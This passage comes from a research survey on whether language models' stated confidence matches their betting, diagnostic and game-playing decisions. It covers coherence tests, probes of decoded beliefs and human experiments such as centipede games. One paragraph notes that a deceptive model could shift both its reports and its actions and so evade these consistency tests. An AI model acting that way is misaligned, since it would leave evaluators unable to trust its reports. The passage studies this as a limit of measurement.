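The market's probability was new evidence, since the paper's sample confidence question does not mention it. A model whose stated confidence is 80% has good reason to lower its estimate and bet less when it learns that the market's probability is 30%. But any compromise between the two is still above 30%, so the new evidence does not explain betting on the other side. Each model mostly chose the same side whether it was maximising money or the logarithm of money, so something stable other than its stated confidence guided its bets.

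Two further tests did not depend on a stated goal. In one, models answering trivia questions could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Models may differ in what they count as unsure, but each should search more often when it is less confident. In the other, a user told the model its answer was wrong. A consistent model should give in more often when it is less confident in its answer. Most models showed the expected pattern in both tests, but only moderately. For two combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence was almost unrelated to searching.

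Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. (A model is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, although seven models are too few to measure it well. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that the models it tested gave informative confidence scores but kept answering when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty and they would have done better to abstain.

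Pal and colleagues see two likely explanations. Their ways of measuring confidence may miss the belief that guides the model's actions, or the model may have no fixed belief to measure. They suspect both are partly true.

### A test that does not assume preferences

Yamin and colleagues did not specify the models' preferences, and assumed only that the value of an action depends on the action and the truth, not on the evidence. Without this restriction, any choice could be explained as what the model preferred given that evidence. Their test also allows for agents that are only nearly rational. They define these as agents that tend to choose actions with higher expected value, but may choose with some randomness or stick close to a habit.

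The test has two conditions, and reports that break either one cannot be the beliefs of any such agent. One condition is sufficiency: once we know the report, knowing the agent's action should not help us predict the truth any better. Suppose that a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and then diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 45% of those 50 have the disease and only 15% of the others do, the model must have used information that it left out of its reports. Preferences can't explain the difference, because an agent that believed 30% in every case would have had the same reasons to diagnose each patient and could only have picked the 50 at random.

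The other condition is that actions follow the reports. As the reported probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. This rules out an agent that reports and acts at random, which would pass the sufficiency test. Yamin and colleagues proved that if an agent meets both conditions, its behaviour in that task is indistinguishable from that of a nearly rational agent that believes its own reports.

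They asked for reports and decisions in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other. This also let them pose the same decision repeatedly and count how often the model chose each action.

The models estimated the chance of heart disease, diabetes, a child's fever or a baby's colic from short patient descriptions. They then diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. There were 200 cases for each condition, with five repetitions. All sixteen combinations of model and condition failed the sufficiency test. To see how badly, the researchers measured how much better they could predict the truth from the report and the action together than from the report alone:

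| Model | Average reduction in squared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

The stronger models' reports therefore left out little of what their decisions revealed. The results fit the second condition better. Only Llama's actions on fever clearly moved against its reports, though for diabetes no model's actions clearly followed its reports.

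These failures count against treating a single report as the belief, but they leave open whether reports and decisions come from the same belief. A model's answers to a repeated question typically varied with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If a report and a decision are both noisy signs of one hidden belief, the decision will add information to the report, just as a second thermometer reading adds information to the first.

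### Probabilities that do not add up

Researchers also compare reports with one another. The rules of probability require the chance of rain plus the chance of wind to equal the chance of both plus the chance of at least one. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used identities of this kind in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* and found that language models often break them in much the same ways as people do.

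Yamin and colleagues tested whether models average correctly over an unknown fact. Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance that a patient smokes, and a heart disease risk of 50% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers. Its overall estimate of the patient's risk should be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 32%. The models' errors on this test were usually much larger than those of a statistical predictor trained on the true rates. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here.

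In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. An agent with no new evidence has no reason to expect its probabilities to move in a particular direction, but the models' probabilities drifted during the early answers.

On the third view, an agent can break these rules and still have beliefs. A model might report 40% where its other answers imply 32%, and consistently act on the 40%. People break the same rules, and we still explain their actions by what they believe. But incoherence limits what an observer can predict. Even if we knew what the model believes about smokers and non-smokers, we could not reliably predict what it believes about a patient whose smoking habits it doesn't know.

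### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested the third view directly. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model gave three probability judgements and made thirteen decisions. Some decisions came with an instruction such as "act if the probability is at least 20%", and others came with the payoffs of a bet or a statement of how much worse one kind of error was than the other.

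A simplified example shows how they estimate the hidden belief. Suppose that a model's belief that Jamie is the werewolf is either 0.2 or 0.6, and we start out thinking these equally likely. Earlier cases show how the model tends to act at each level:

| Hidden belief | Accepts a certain bet | Votes to eliminate Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 80% |

The model accepts the bet. By Bayes' rule, there is now a 75% chance that its belief is 0.6 and a 25% chance that it is 0.2, because a model with the higher belief is three times as likely to accept (0.9 versus 0.3). We can then predict about a 63% chance that it will vote to eliminate Jamie (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.8), and that it will report a probability of around 50% (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6). The full method allows every belief between 0 and 1 and makes predictions about cases it has not seen.

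The predictions were accurate for the most capable of the nine models. They ranked two cases with different outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. They were much worse for weak models and broadly improved with general capability. Allowing for a second hidden number made almost no difference.

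One plain numerical report was nearly as useful as all the other answers combined. For the best models, it gave over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. So in these settings, the view that agents act on their stated beliefs is close to right for the strongest models, but much less so for weaker ones.

Weaker models also applied different standards to equivalent decisions. An agent trying to maximise points should accept a bet that gains 2 points or loses 1 if the probability of winning is at least 33.3%. It should therefore treat the bet the same way as an instruction to act at 33.3% or above. Weaker models often needed a higher hidden belief to accept the bet than to follow the instruction. A model that reports 60% but declines a two-to-one bet may therefore have a belief but apply a stricter standard to bets. The strongest models showed little of this difference.

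These results look much better for language models than those of Pal and colleagues, partly because the tests have different standards. Smolin and Wilder learn from examples how a model handles each kind of decision. A model that always needs a belief of 70% to accept a two-to-one bet is predictable, so it counts as coherent. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the best one for the goal they set, so a model that consistently follows an unusual rule can fail. Pal and colleagues also took some of their confidence measures from a bare "true" or "false", whereas Smolin and Wilder had models reason before every answer.

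The models differed too. Pal and colleagues tested models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generation, while the strongest models in the later study were versions of GPT-5.6. Capability probably explains part of the difference but not all of it, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

Asking for a report and a decision in separate conversations can produce mismatches between them. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A report from one conversation can therefore disagree with a decision from another even if each follows the belief reached in its own conversation. This resembles the two separate draws in Wolff and Folli's model of people.

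This view leaves open what has the belief. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to an entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the model in general. If so, tests that use separate conversations for reports and choices compare two closely related agents.

### Whether prediction is enough

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that language models have beliefs, because the hidden number might only summarise the prompt. For example, if a model's answers about kidney disease all rose with the patient's age, a number that tracked age would predict them all.

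The best evidence against this is that the strongest models' hidden numbers behave like probabilities. When the instructions change the stakes, these models change their threshold for acting by about the right amount. The link between hidden beliefs and decisions can also be learned in two settings and used to predict decisions in the third. If the numbers were only scores for features such as age or suspicious behaviour in Werewolf, they would not relate to betting odds in the same way across settings.

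Predicting a model's reports and choices well can still leave the level of its belief uncertain. Suppose that a model halves every probability before reporting it, and acts when it believes an event is more than 40% likely. When it believes 60%, it reports 30% and acts. An observer could not tell it from a model that believes 30% and acts on anything above 20%. Its reports meet both of Yamin and colleagues' conditions, because halving preserves all the information and keeps the cases in the same order. Smolin and Wilder assume that reports equal the hidden belief on average, so they would also infer 30%.

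We can check for this by giving the model an explicit threshold for acting. If we tell this model to act at 20%, it will start acting when its reports reach 10%, which shows that its reports are too low. The strongest models started acting when their reports were close to the instructed thresholds, so their reports were probably on the right scale. But a model trying to deceive us could adjust its actions as well as its reports, and Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not catch a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver.

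Some philosophers require more than successful prediction before attributing beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations of the world as well as dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions for having representations, but regard the evidence from models' behaviour in games as suggestive but not decisive. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely.

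Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if its behaviour makes sense in terms of them, whether or not they are real beliefs. This is enough for asking whether reports match choices, but not for explaining why they match, since two systems could give the same answers for different reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Evidence from a model's internal activations may help explain the match.

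### What carries over to games

Most of these tasks are decisions by a single agent. When the model makes a decision about a patient's kidneys, for example, no other agent tries to anticipate it or responds to it. Even in the Werewolf cases, the model reads a transcript and answers questions about a player's role, and no one reacts to its answers.

The sufficiency test is fairly easy to apply to a game in which two players choose once, at the same time. The unknown is the opponent's action instead of an illness. Among cases in which a player reports a 40% chance of Green, the player's own choice should not help us predict whether the opponent chose Green. The test would still work if the player cared about the opponent's payoff, because that payoff also depends only on the two actions.

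Repeated games are harder to handle because they can violate the assumption that the value of an action depends only on the action and the truth. Rutström and Wilcox's row players sometimes had good reason to give up points so that their partners would not learn to avoid Left. That reason depended on the history of play, so players with the same belief about the next move could sensibly choose differently.

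A player may also have a belief and deliberately not act on it. The equilibrium caller in the betting game calls two-thirds of the time, regardless of how often it thinks the bettor bluffs. We therefore cannot infer that belief from its calls, and an honest report of the belief would not help us predict them.

When economists don't know what players in a game believe, they often assume that the players' beliefs are correct. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* objects that this can credit players with knowing what the researcher wants to find out. Without the assumption, simple games of proposal and response give only upper and lower limits on how common each type of decision-maker is. Castillo, Cross and Freer similarly note that players who fail a test that assumes equilibrium may have been irrational, or may have acted sensibly on mistaken beliefs about what the others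 would do.

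## Where the gap arises in language models

When a language model plays a game badly, it may have misjudged its opponent, failed to report what it had worked out, or failed to act on it. Coherence tests like those above can show that a model's reports and choices disagree, but not which step went wrong. Researchers who also know the truth about the opponent can narrow this down by scoring the model's beliefs and choices separately. They can also decode a belief from the model's activations, or supply a correct belief and see whether the model uses it.

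### Decoded and stated beliefs

Sobotka and colleagues compared decoded and stated beliefs in three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). The models played two-action matrix games against an opponent with a fixed policy, the three-player poker game described earlier, and The Chameleon. In The Chameleon, every player except one, the chameleon, knows which word on a public list of sixteen is the secret word. The players take turns giving a one-word clue, then vote on who the chameleon is.

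Decoded beliefs were more accurate than stated ones in four of five comparisons: the opponent's policy, the Nash equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder method. They measured how closely the model's hidden state lined up with its internal representation of each word, rather than training a probe. Some stated beliefs were barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer.

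The simple predictor described in the first section, which saw only the visible facts of the game, stayed near chance on the opponent's type. This suggests that the probe reads the type from the model instead of computing it itself. Suppose the prompt names two types, one that plays A 28% of the time and one that plays A 63% of the time. Every A is then evidence for the second type, but in a game where the percentages are swapped, it is evidence for the first. A linear predictor gives an A in a particular round the same weight in every game, so it can't be right in both. A linear probe can be right in both only if the model has already combined the moves with the percentages.

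The researchers also tested how quickly a probe learns, since a probe that has to learn the whole calculation itself should need many examples. They trained probes on growing portions of the data and used each to predict the next portion. In the best layers of Llama and Qwen3, these predictions reduced the number of bits needed to list the opponents' types by about 45%. The reduction for gpt-oss was only 17%, so the evidence that its hidden states contain a ready-made belief is weaker.

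Even with these checks, the comparison between probes and reports favours the probes. The probes for the opponent's policy were trained on 2,600 games with known answers, while the models had no such examples. The prompt also asked for the opponent's "most likely policy", which is not always the best forecast. For example, if every policy was equally likely beforehand and the opponent has played A in its only move so far, the most likely policy is to play A every time, but the best forecast is a 2/3 chance of A. A model that answered the question correctly would therefore look less accurate than the probe. The two answers are close after many rounds, so the prompt's wording can explain only part of the difference, and this explanation doesn't apply to the chameleon's identity.

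Sobotka and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their beliefs. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, was about as accurate as the best open model. The other two reasoned in writing before answering, and their stated beliefs were much more accurate in almost every comparison. The researchers had no access to these models' activations, so we do not know whether the models' hidden states contain more accurate beliefs than the ones they stated.

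### Errors in forming and updating beliefs

Decoded beliefs were unreliable when the inference took several steps. When the prompt gave each type's policy, probes on the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had one policy for red rounds and another for blue rounds. In the hardest version, accuracy was sometimes close to chance. The prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out the equilibrium policies before comparing them with the opponent's moves. A more flexible probe showed the same decline, which suggests that the models had not inferred the type, rather than having stored it in a form a linear probe could not read.

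GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with two sets of policies than with one. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the second set gave these models extra evidence to work through in writing.

Llama's decoded beliefs also became less responsive as a game went on, changing by about the right amount in early rounds but too little later. In the example above, seeing an A should multiply the odds on the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, so a player who starts at 50% should move to 69%. A player who makes only half the correct change on the researchers' logarithmic scale would multiply the odds by 1.5 and move to 60%.

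In the matrix games, the correlation between how the decoded beliefs changed and how they should have changed fell below half its initial value by round 10. In poker and The Chameleon, it fell that far by the third turn. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted in the same direction, but more slowly.

A different problem appeared in poker, where Llama 3.1 70B's stated beliefs about the opponent's hand seemed to depend little on the opponent's actions. Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* compared 1,084 of these beliefs with two Bayesian calculations, one using only the cards and the other also using the opponent's actions. The beliefs were slightly closer to the first. The model also gave "trash" hands a 17% probability when the Bayesian figure was 66%.

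The model changed its beliefs by three to six times as much as it should have, but the changes had almost no relation to the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). Sobotka and colleagues found changes that were too small, but they measured decoded beliefs in different games. In both studies, the size of the change did not match the strength of the evidence.

A model can also write plausible descriptions of its opponents that are no better than guesses. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had agents built on Claude Sonnet play 100 hands of poker at a time and keep notes on one another. After writing a note, these agents changed their play more than agents without notes did at arbitrary points in a game. But only 31 of the 56 labels the researchers checked were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the table average, though more emphatic labels did tend to go to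 players who differed more. All the players were copies of the same model, so there may have been little difference between them to notice.

### From belief to choice

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether open models act on their beliefs by calculating what each model would have earned in the matrix games if it had played the best response to its decoded belief. Playing that response would have raised its payoff in about 95% of games, and the result was similar for stated beliefs.

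The 95% figure exaggerates the problem because it includes very small losses. The researchers averaged the model's payoff over the probabilities it gave to its actions, so a model that chose the better action with 99% probability would still count as falling short. However, the conclusion was the same when they used only the action the model ranked highest, and the average losses were large. Llama got only 34% of the way from random play to perfect play.

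Much of this failure had nothing to do with beliefs about the opponent. In the researchers' sample prompt, action A pays 4.2 or 4.4 and action B pays 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better whatever the opponent does. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so about half the games have an action that is always better. We can also calculate how well a player would do by treating the opponent's two actions as equally likely and choosing the action with the higher average payoff. This calculation assumes that the opponents' policies were spread evenly, as they were when the researchers trained the probes.

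| How the player chooses | Distance covered from random to perfect play |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B's own choices | 34% |
| Best response to a belief of 50% in every game | 87% |
| Best response to Llama's decoded belief | 98% |

Comparing the payoffs properly, even with no information about the opponent, would have produced most of the improvement. The decoded belief about the opponent adds only the last 11 points. These games are therefore good evidence that Llama chose badly, but much weaker evidence that it failed to use that belief.

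One cause of the gap was Llama's preference for the letter A. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, Llama often chose it with a probability above 90%, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first.

The researchers tested whether the decoded belief influences the choice by altering the hidden state to steer the model towards believing it faced a different opponent. They then checked whether its play moved closer to how it plays against that opponent. In the matrix games it did so in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Steering gpt-oss in poker had almost no effect. Steering also failed in The Chameleon, where the method for reading the secret word had already worked poorly.

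A weak effect could mean that the probe found only part of a richer representation on which the model bases its choice. Sobotka and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that the information was still available to the model, since they could decode the truth about the opponent even from the late layers, where the model selects an action. In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's next action became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. This order suggests that the model infers the opponent's type before choosing an action, but does not prove that the inference causes the choice.

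When the researchers also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably and their preference for A weakened, but their payoffs did not reliably rise. A better belief helps little if the model does not compare the payoffs properly.

A model can also choose well when researchers cannot find the belief they expect. In the version where the opponent's type was hardest to decode, Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%. The models may have responded directly to the payoffs and past moves without first identifying the type.

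The prompts in these experiments told the open models to reply with only an action. GPT-5.4 mini also answered without reasoning, but it had only a small gap in the two-action games, where playing the best response to its own stated belief would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of games. In the three-action games, this rose to 28.1%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly stopped favouring particular letters when they reasoned first, but the published payoff comparison covers only GPT-5.4 mini.

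### Using a supplied belief

Models that reason before answering can often act on a belief that someone gives them. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, told models how many steps ahead their opponent was thinking and checked whether they chose the best response. They used three games, each played once:

- In the beauty contest, players pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is 2/3 and unthinking players average 50, the next levels pick about 33, 22 and 15.
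- In the money request game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The best reply to 20 is therefore 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on.
- The third game is a table of payoffs with six unlabelled actions per player. The researchers made it up so that models could not rely on having read about it.

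OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek R1 could follow an assigned belief through many levels, and reasoning models were clearly better at this than non-reasoning models. Arithmetic was the main source of error in the beauty contest, and accepting answers within 10% of the correct number, instead of 5%, often improved the results considerably. These models date from early 2025, so even then the belief-action gap in Llama was not a general limit on language models.

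The models also formed different beliefs about different opponents when free to do so. In the beauty contest, o3 usually chose as if it were thinking two steps ahead against a human, but chose the equilibrium against an expert or another language model. The opponents were only descriptions in a prompt, so the study could not test whether these beliefs were accurate.

Acting on a belief was harder when the right policy was random. The money request game has no stable pair of fixed requests, because the best replies form a cycle. Several models identified this and chose amounts from the random equilibrium policy, but they requested the same one or few amounts nearly every time.

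Xie and colleagues compared using a belief with inferring one in the same game. They gave GPT-5.4 the record of a hide-and-seek match up to a certain round and asked it to forecast the opponent's next move and choose its own. In one condition, it received its own earlier estimate of what the opponent expected it to do. In another, it received the opponent's true belief:

| Belief supplied to GPT-5.4 | Squared error of its forecast | Agreement with the best action |
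|---|---|---|
| Its own estimate | 0.043 | 36 of 54 (66.7%) |
| The opponent's true belief | 0.015 | 52 of 54 (96.3%) |

Beliefs taken from other matches led to much worse choices than the true ones, so the model was using the content of the belief and not just responding to the extra line in the prompt. The sample was only 54 decisions from six matches, but the improvement was large.

When the model is given the opponent's true belief, it needs only one step to predict the opponent's likely move from that belief and the opponent's role. It does not have to work out how the opponent reached the belief, which may have depended on the whole match.

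Asking GPT-5.4 to infer the opponent's belief itself did not reliably improve its forecasts. In 24 further matches, the squared error of its forecasts was 0.064 when it gave only a forecast and 0.059 when it also reported the opponent's belief, a difference well within the range of chance. Its belief reports had an average squared error of 0.027, worse than the 0.013 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

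The match histories did contain useful information. A separate predictor, trained on other matches and shown the same histories, had a forecast error of only 0.019. However, the predictor had already learned from its training matches how these opponents behave, while GPT-5.4 had to work this out during each short match.

GPT-5.4 could also do the calculation. When the researchers gave it the opponent's exact rules, its forecasts were within 0.001 of the true probability for 52 of 54 decisions. In a pilot with three kinds of prompt, it chose the best response to its own stated forecast in all 54 decisions for each prompt. Its main difficulty in this game was therefore working out from the history what kind of opponent it faced.

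Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, had the same weakness. The researchers trained it to forecast an opponent's next move, using prompts that described the opponent's type and settings. Its squared error was 0.012 with this description and 0.052 without it. They then trained it further with the description missing from half of the examples. Its error without the description was then 32% lower than after the same amount of further training with the description in every example. Forecasts of opponents that reason about the player improved, but forecasts of the simplest opponents got worse.

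### Better play without accurate beliefs

Training can improve a model's results without giving it accurate beliefs. Xie and colleagues trained another version of Qwen2.5-7B on examples of the best reply to the opponent's move. In 50-round matches of hide-and-seek against an opponent with recursive theory of mind to a depth of two, its average score rose from −13.5 to 2.3 as the seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as the hider.

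Tossing a coin would average 0 in either role. The trained model had therefore mostly stopped being easy to exploit, which requires only becoming less predictable. A second version, trained to write out a prediction before acting, also played better, but its reports of the opponent's belief were less accurate than always answering 50%. The researchers tested these reports on only six short histories.

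Using a larger model did not solve the problem either. Against the same opponent, the untrained Qwen2.5-72B scored −13.0 as the seeker and −16.1 as the hider, while the 3B version scored −4.9 and −11.1.

Two other results for Qwen2.5-7B show that the point of failure can move. Before training, the researchers had the model write down the opponent's likely move, the best reply and its final action. The final action always matched the reply it had chosen. As the hider, it chose the right reply to its own prediction 96% of the time. As the seeker, it often failed to turn its prediction into a suitable action. Its reply was right only 39% of the time, because it usually avoided the predicted action when it should have copied it.

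After reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate forecasts and consistent answers, the model's replies followed from its stated forecasts more than 99% of the time. But those forecasts were less accurate than always predicting 50%, and the model lost an average of 4.4 points per match.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a larger experiment, in which 2,099 model agents and 251 people played repeated games against computer opponents. The agents were separate runs of four models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The researchers collected the model data between August and October 2025, so the results are weak evidence about more recent models.

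In the inspection game, the participant is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Working pays more if an inspection is more likely than not, and shirking pays more otherwise. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the employee's choices. The researchers asked some agents to predict the employer's choice before making their own:

| Participant | Average payoff when choosing directly | Average payoff when predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
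|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| People | About 27 | Not tested | Not tested |

Gemini's payoff rose by more than half even though its predictions were less accurate than guesses. This is probably because the models had been too predictable. When choosing directly, DeepSeek worked in only 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 5%, so the employer could learn to inspect nearly every time. After predicting first, they worked in 40% and 47% of rounds. A wrong prediction can still help by making a model vary its choices, although GPT-4.1 probably also gained from predicting correctly more often.

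Predicting first does not always help. It made no significant difference to DeepSeek's overall payoff in a second game, based on rock-paper-scissors. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for a prediction and a best reply before each move, without extended reasoning, it gained 9.0 points per match as the hider but had no clear advantage as the seeker. Predicting first lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by about 27 points as the seeker and 32 as the hider against an opponent that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones.

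Sohail and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the participants' choices by fitting several learning rules. The most sophisticated rule for the inspection game, influence play, updates the employee's belief that the employer will *not* inspect:

new belief = old belief + η × (how much more the employer's last choice favoured not inspecting than expected) + κ × (how much more the employee worked than the employer expected)

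The last term is there because an employer who sees more work than expected should become less likely to inspect. If κ is 0, the rule becomes a form of fictitious play. Influence play gave the best fit for people and GPT-5. It also fitted Gemini and GPT-4.1 best when they predicted first, while fictitious play fitted DeepSeek best.

Gemini's choices fitted a sophisticated rule, but its own predictions were worse than guesses, so fitting such a rule does not show that a model has accurate beliefs. The best-fitting rule can also describe behaviour poorly. When DeepSeek chose directly, the best fit was a reinforcement-learning rule without any beliefs about the employer, but agents simulated with that rule worked in 66% of rounds, compared with 1% for the real ones. Influence play closely reproduced how often people worked, how often they switched and how much they earned. For GPT-5, it reproduced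 everything except the switching.

In the game based on rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 outscored people against opponents at each of three levels of reasoning. It did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. The beliefs inferred from its choices were also more accurate about the opponent's level than those inferred from people's choices. However, GPT-5 could see the last ten rounds in its prompt, whereas people had to remember them. The comparison of beliefs covered only participants whose choices fitted the deepest level of reasoning, which included most of the GPT-5 agents but fewer than half of the people. There was no significant link in any group tested between how often participants seemed to reason at the right level for their opponent and how much they scored.

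## Whether the gap depends on shared or opposed interests

In the closest comparison so far, people acted on their stated beliefs more often when interests were opposed than when they were shared, although this may reflect what they wanted rather than how well they reasoned. We might have expected people to take more care to act on their beliefs when interests are shared. A false belief can do more harm with a partner than with an opponent, since an equilibrium policy limits the damage only against an opponent.

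There is very little evidence on whether the gap between stated beliefs and behaviour depends on shared or opposed interests. A good test would change only how the players' payoffs relate to each other, but changing the payoffs usually also changes which beliefs justify which action. *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games* (Wang, 2015) avoids this problem by using two games in which the total payoffs differ but the same beliefs justify each action.

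### A game with and without joint gains

In a centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue. Wang's version has at most three turns, and the first mover takes the first and the third:

| How the game ends | First mover's points | Second mover's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover stops at once | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Second mover stops | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| First mover stops at the last turn | 40 | 30 | 70 |
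| First mover continues at the last turn | 25 | 45 | 70 |

A selfish first mover who reaches the last turn should stop, because stopping earns 40 and continuing earns 25. A second mover who foresees this should stop a turn earlier and take 40 instead of 30. The first mover should therefore stop at once, even though both players would have earned more at the last turn.

People seldom play this way, and their beliefs about each other could justify continuing. If the first mover thinks the second mover will continue with probability *p*, continuing is worth 40*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which is more than the 20 from stopping when *p* is above 1/3. If the second mover thinks the first mover would continue at the last turn with probability *q*, continuing is worth 45*q* + 30(1 − *q*), which is more than the 40 from stopping when *q* is above 2/3.

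In Wang's other version, the two players' points always add up to 50, about what pairs earned on average in the growing version. Wang divided the 50 points at each ending so that the thresholds were still 1/3 and 2/3.

The experiment had 120 students, 60 in each version. They played fifteen rounds, with a new random pairing each time. Both players decided in advance what to do at each of their turns, so neither could react to the other. They then reported their beliefs. First movers said whether the second mover was more likely to have stopped or continued, and earned 5 points if they were right. Second movers gave a probability for each combination of the first mover's plan and the first mover's guess, and earned points under a quadratic scoring rule.

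First movers chose a best response to their stated beliefs more often in the constant-sum version (*p* = 0.021). Second movers appeared to do the same, but the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.095). Wang describes the rates in both versions as below 100% but not significantly below 80%. The *p*-values appear to come from comparing five session averages with five others, which is a small sample.

### Careless reasoning or concern for the total

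One possible explanation is that people reason less carefully when both players can gain. A player who sees payoffs of 40 and 30 at the end of the game may continue because that outcome looks good, without considering whether the other player will let them reach it. The 19 points in Rutström and Wilcox's game may have tempted row players in a similar way.

Wang proposes that some players care about the players' total points as well as their own. Suppose a player values each outcome at their own points plus 0.6 times the total. For the first mover, stopping at once is worth 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 38. Continuing is worth 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 40 if the second mover stops and 40 + 0.6 × 70 = 82 if the second mover continues. This first mover should continue whatever they believe the second mover will do. A second mover with these preferences should also continue, because stopping is worth 70 and continuing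 is worth either 72 or 87.

Such a first mover might continue even after saying that the second mover will probably stop. Continuing is a best response given what the player wants, but a test based only on the player's own points counts it as a mismatch. In the constant-sum version, the same preference adds 0.6 × 50 = 30 to every outcome, so it doesn't change the best response.

A weaker concern for the total also lowers the thresholds in the growing version:

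| Weight on the total | First mover should continue if *p* is above | Second mover should continue if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 5% | 13% |
| More than 0.5 | Always continues | Always continues |

These preferences don't have to be extreme. A weight of 0.5 on the total means valuing each of the other player's points a third as much as one's own.

The choices fit Wang's explanation. In the growing version, second movers continued more often (*p* = 0.037). First movers more often planned to continue and then stop at the last turn (*p* = 0.058), and they more often expected the second mover to continue (*p* = 0.059). But careless players drawn to the large joint payoff would also continue more often. Wang introduced the model to account for the experiment's results, so these choices are not an independent test of it.

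The direction of the mismatches could show whether they come from concern for the total or from carelessness. Concern for the total can make players continue when the selfish best response is to stop, but it can't make them stop when the selfish best response is to continue. Careless players should sometimes do both. Wang's rates combine the two kinds of mismatch. A separate task in which players choose between fixed splits of money could also measure how much each person cares about the total, without involving beliefs.

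Part of the difference may instead come from how Wang measured beliefs. Suppose a first mover thinks there is a 40% chance that the second mover will continue. Continuing earns 22 points on average, so even a selfish player should continue. But this player has to report that the second mover is more likely to stop, so the test counts the choice as a mismatch. We don't know whether such beliefs, between 1/3 and 1/2, were equally common in the two versions.

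Second movers reported probabilities, which avoids this problem, but their test, as Wang describes it, seems to use the wrong probability. It compares the 2/3 threshold with the overall probability that the first mover continues twice. The second mover's choice only matters if the first mover has already continued once, so the test should use the probability of continuing again given that first move. For example, a second mover might put a 50% chance on the first mover stopping immediately, 10% on continuing once and then stopping, and 40% on continuing twice. The probability of continuing again after the first move is then 0.4/0.5, or 80%, which justifies continuing even though 40% does not.

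Equal thresholds also don't guarantee that players lose the same amount from a mistake. Halving every difference between the payoffs would leave both thresholds unchanged but halve what players lose by ignoring them.

### Other evidence from constant-sum games

Rey-Biel used constant-sum games partly to keep concern for the other player out of the results. The payoffs in those games add up to £12. If a player values each of the other's pounds at a fraction *a* of their own, an outcome that pays them *x* is worth

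*x* + *a*(12 − *x*) = (1 − *a*)*x* + 12*a*.

This increases linearly with *x* as long as *a* is below 1, so the best response is the same as for a selfish player. A player who dislikes unequal splits could still choose differently. To study this, Rey-Biel made an equal split possible in half of the sessions and impossible in the others.

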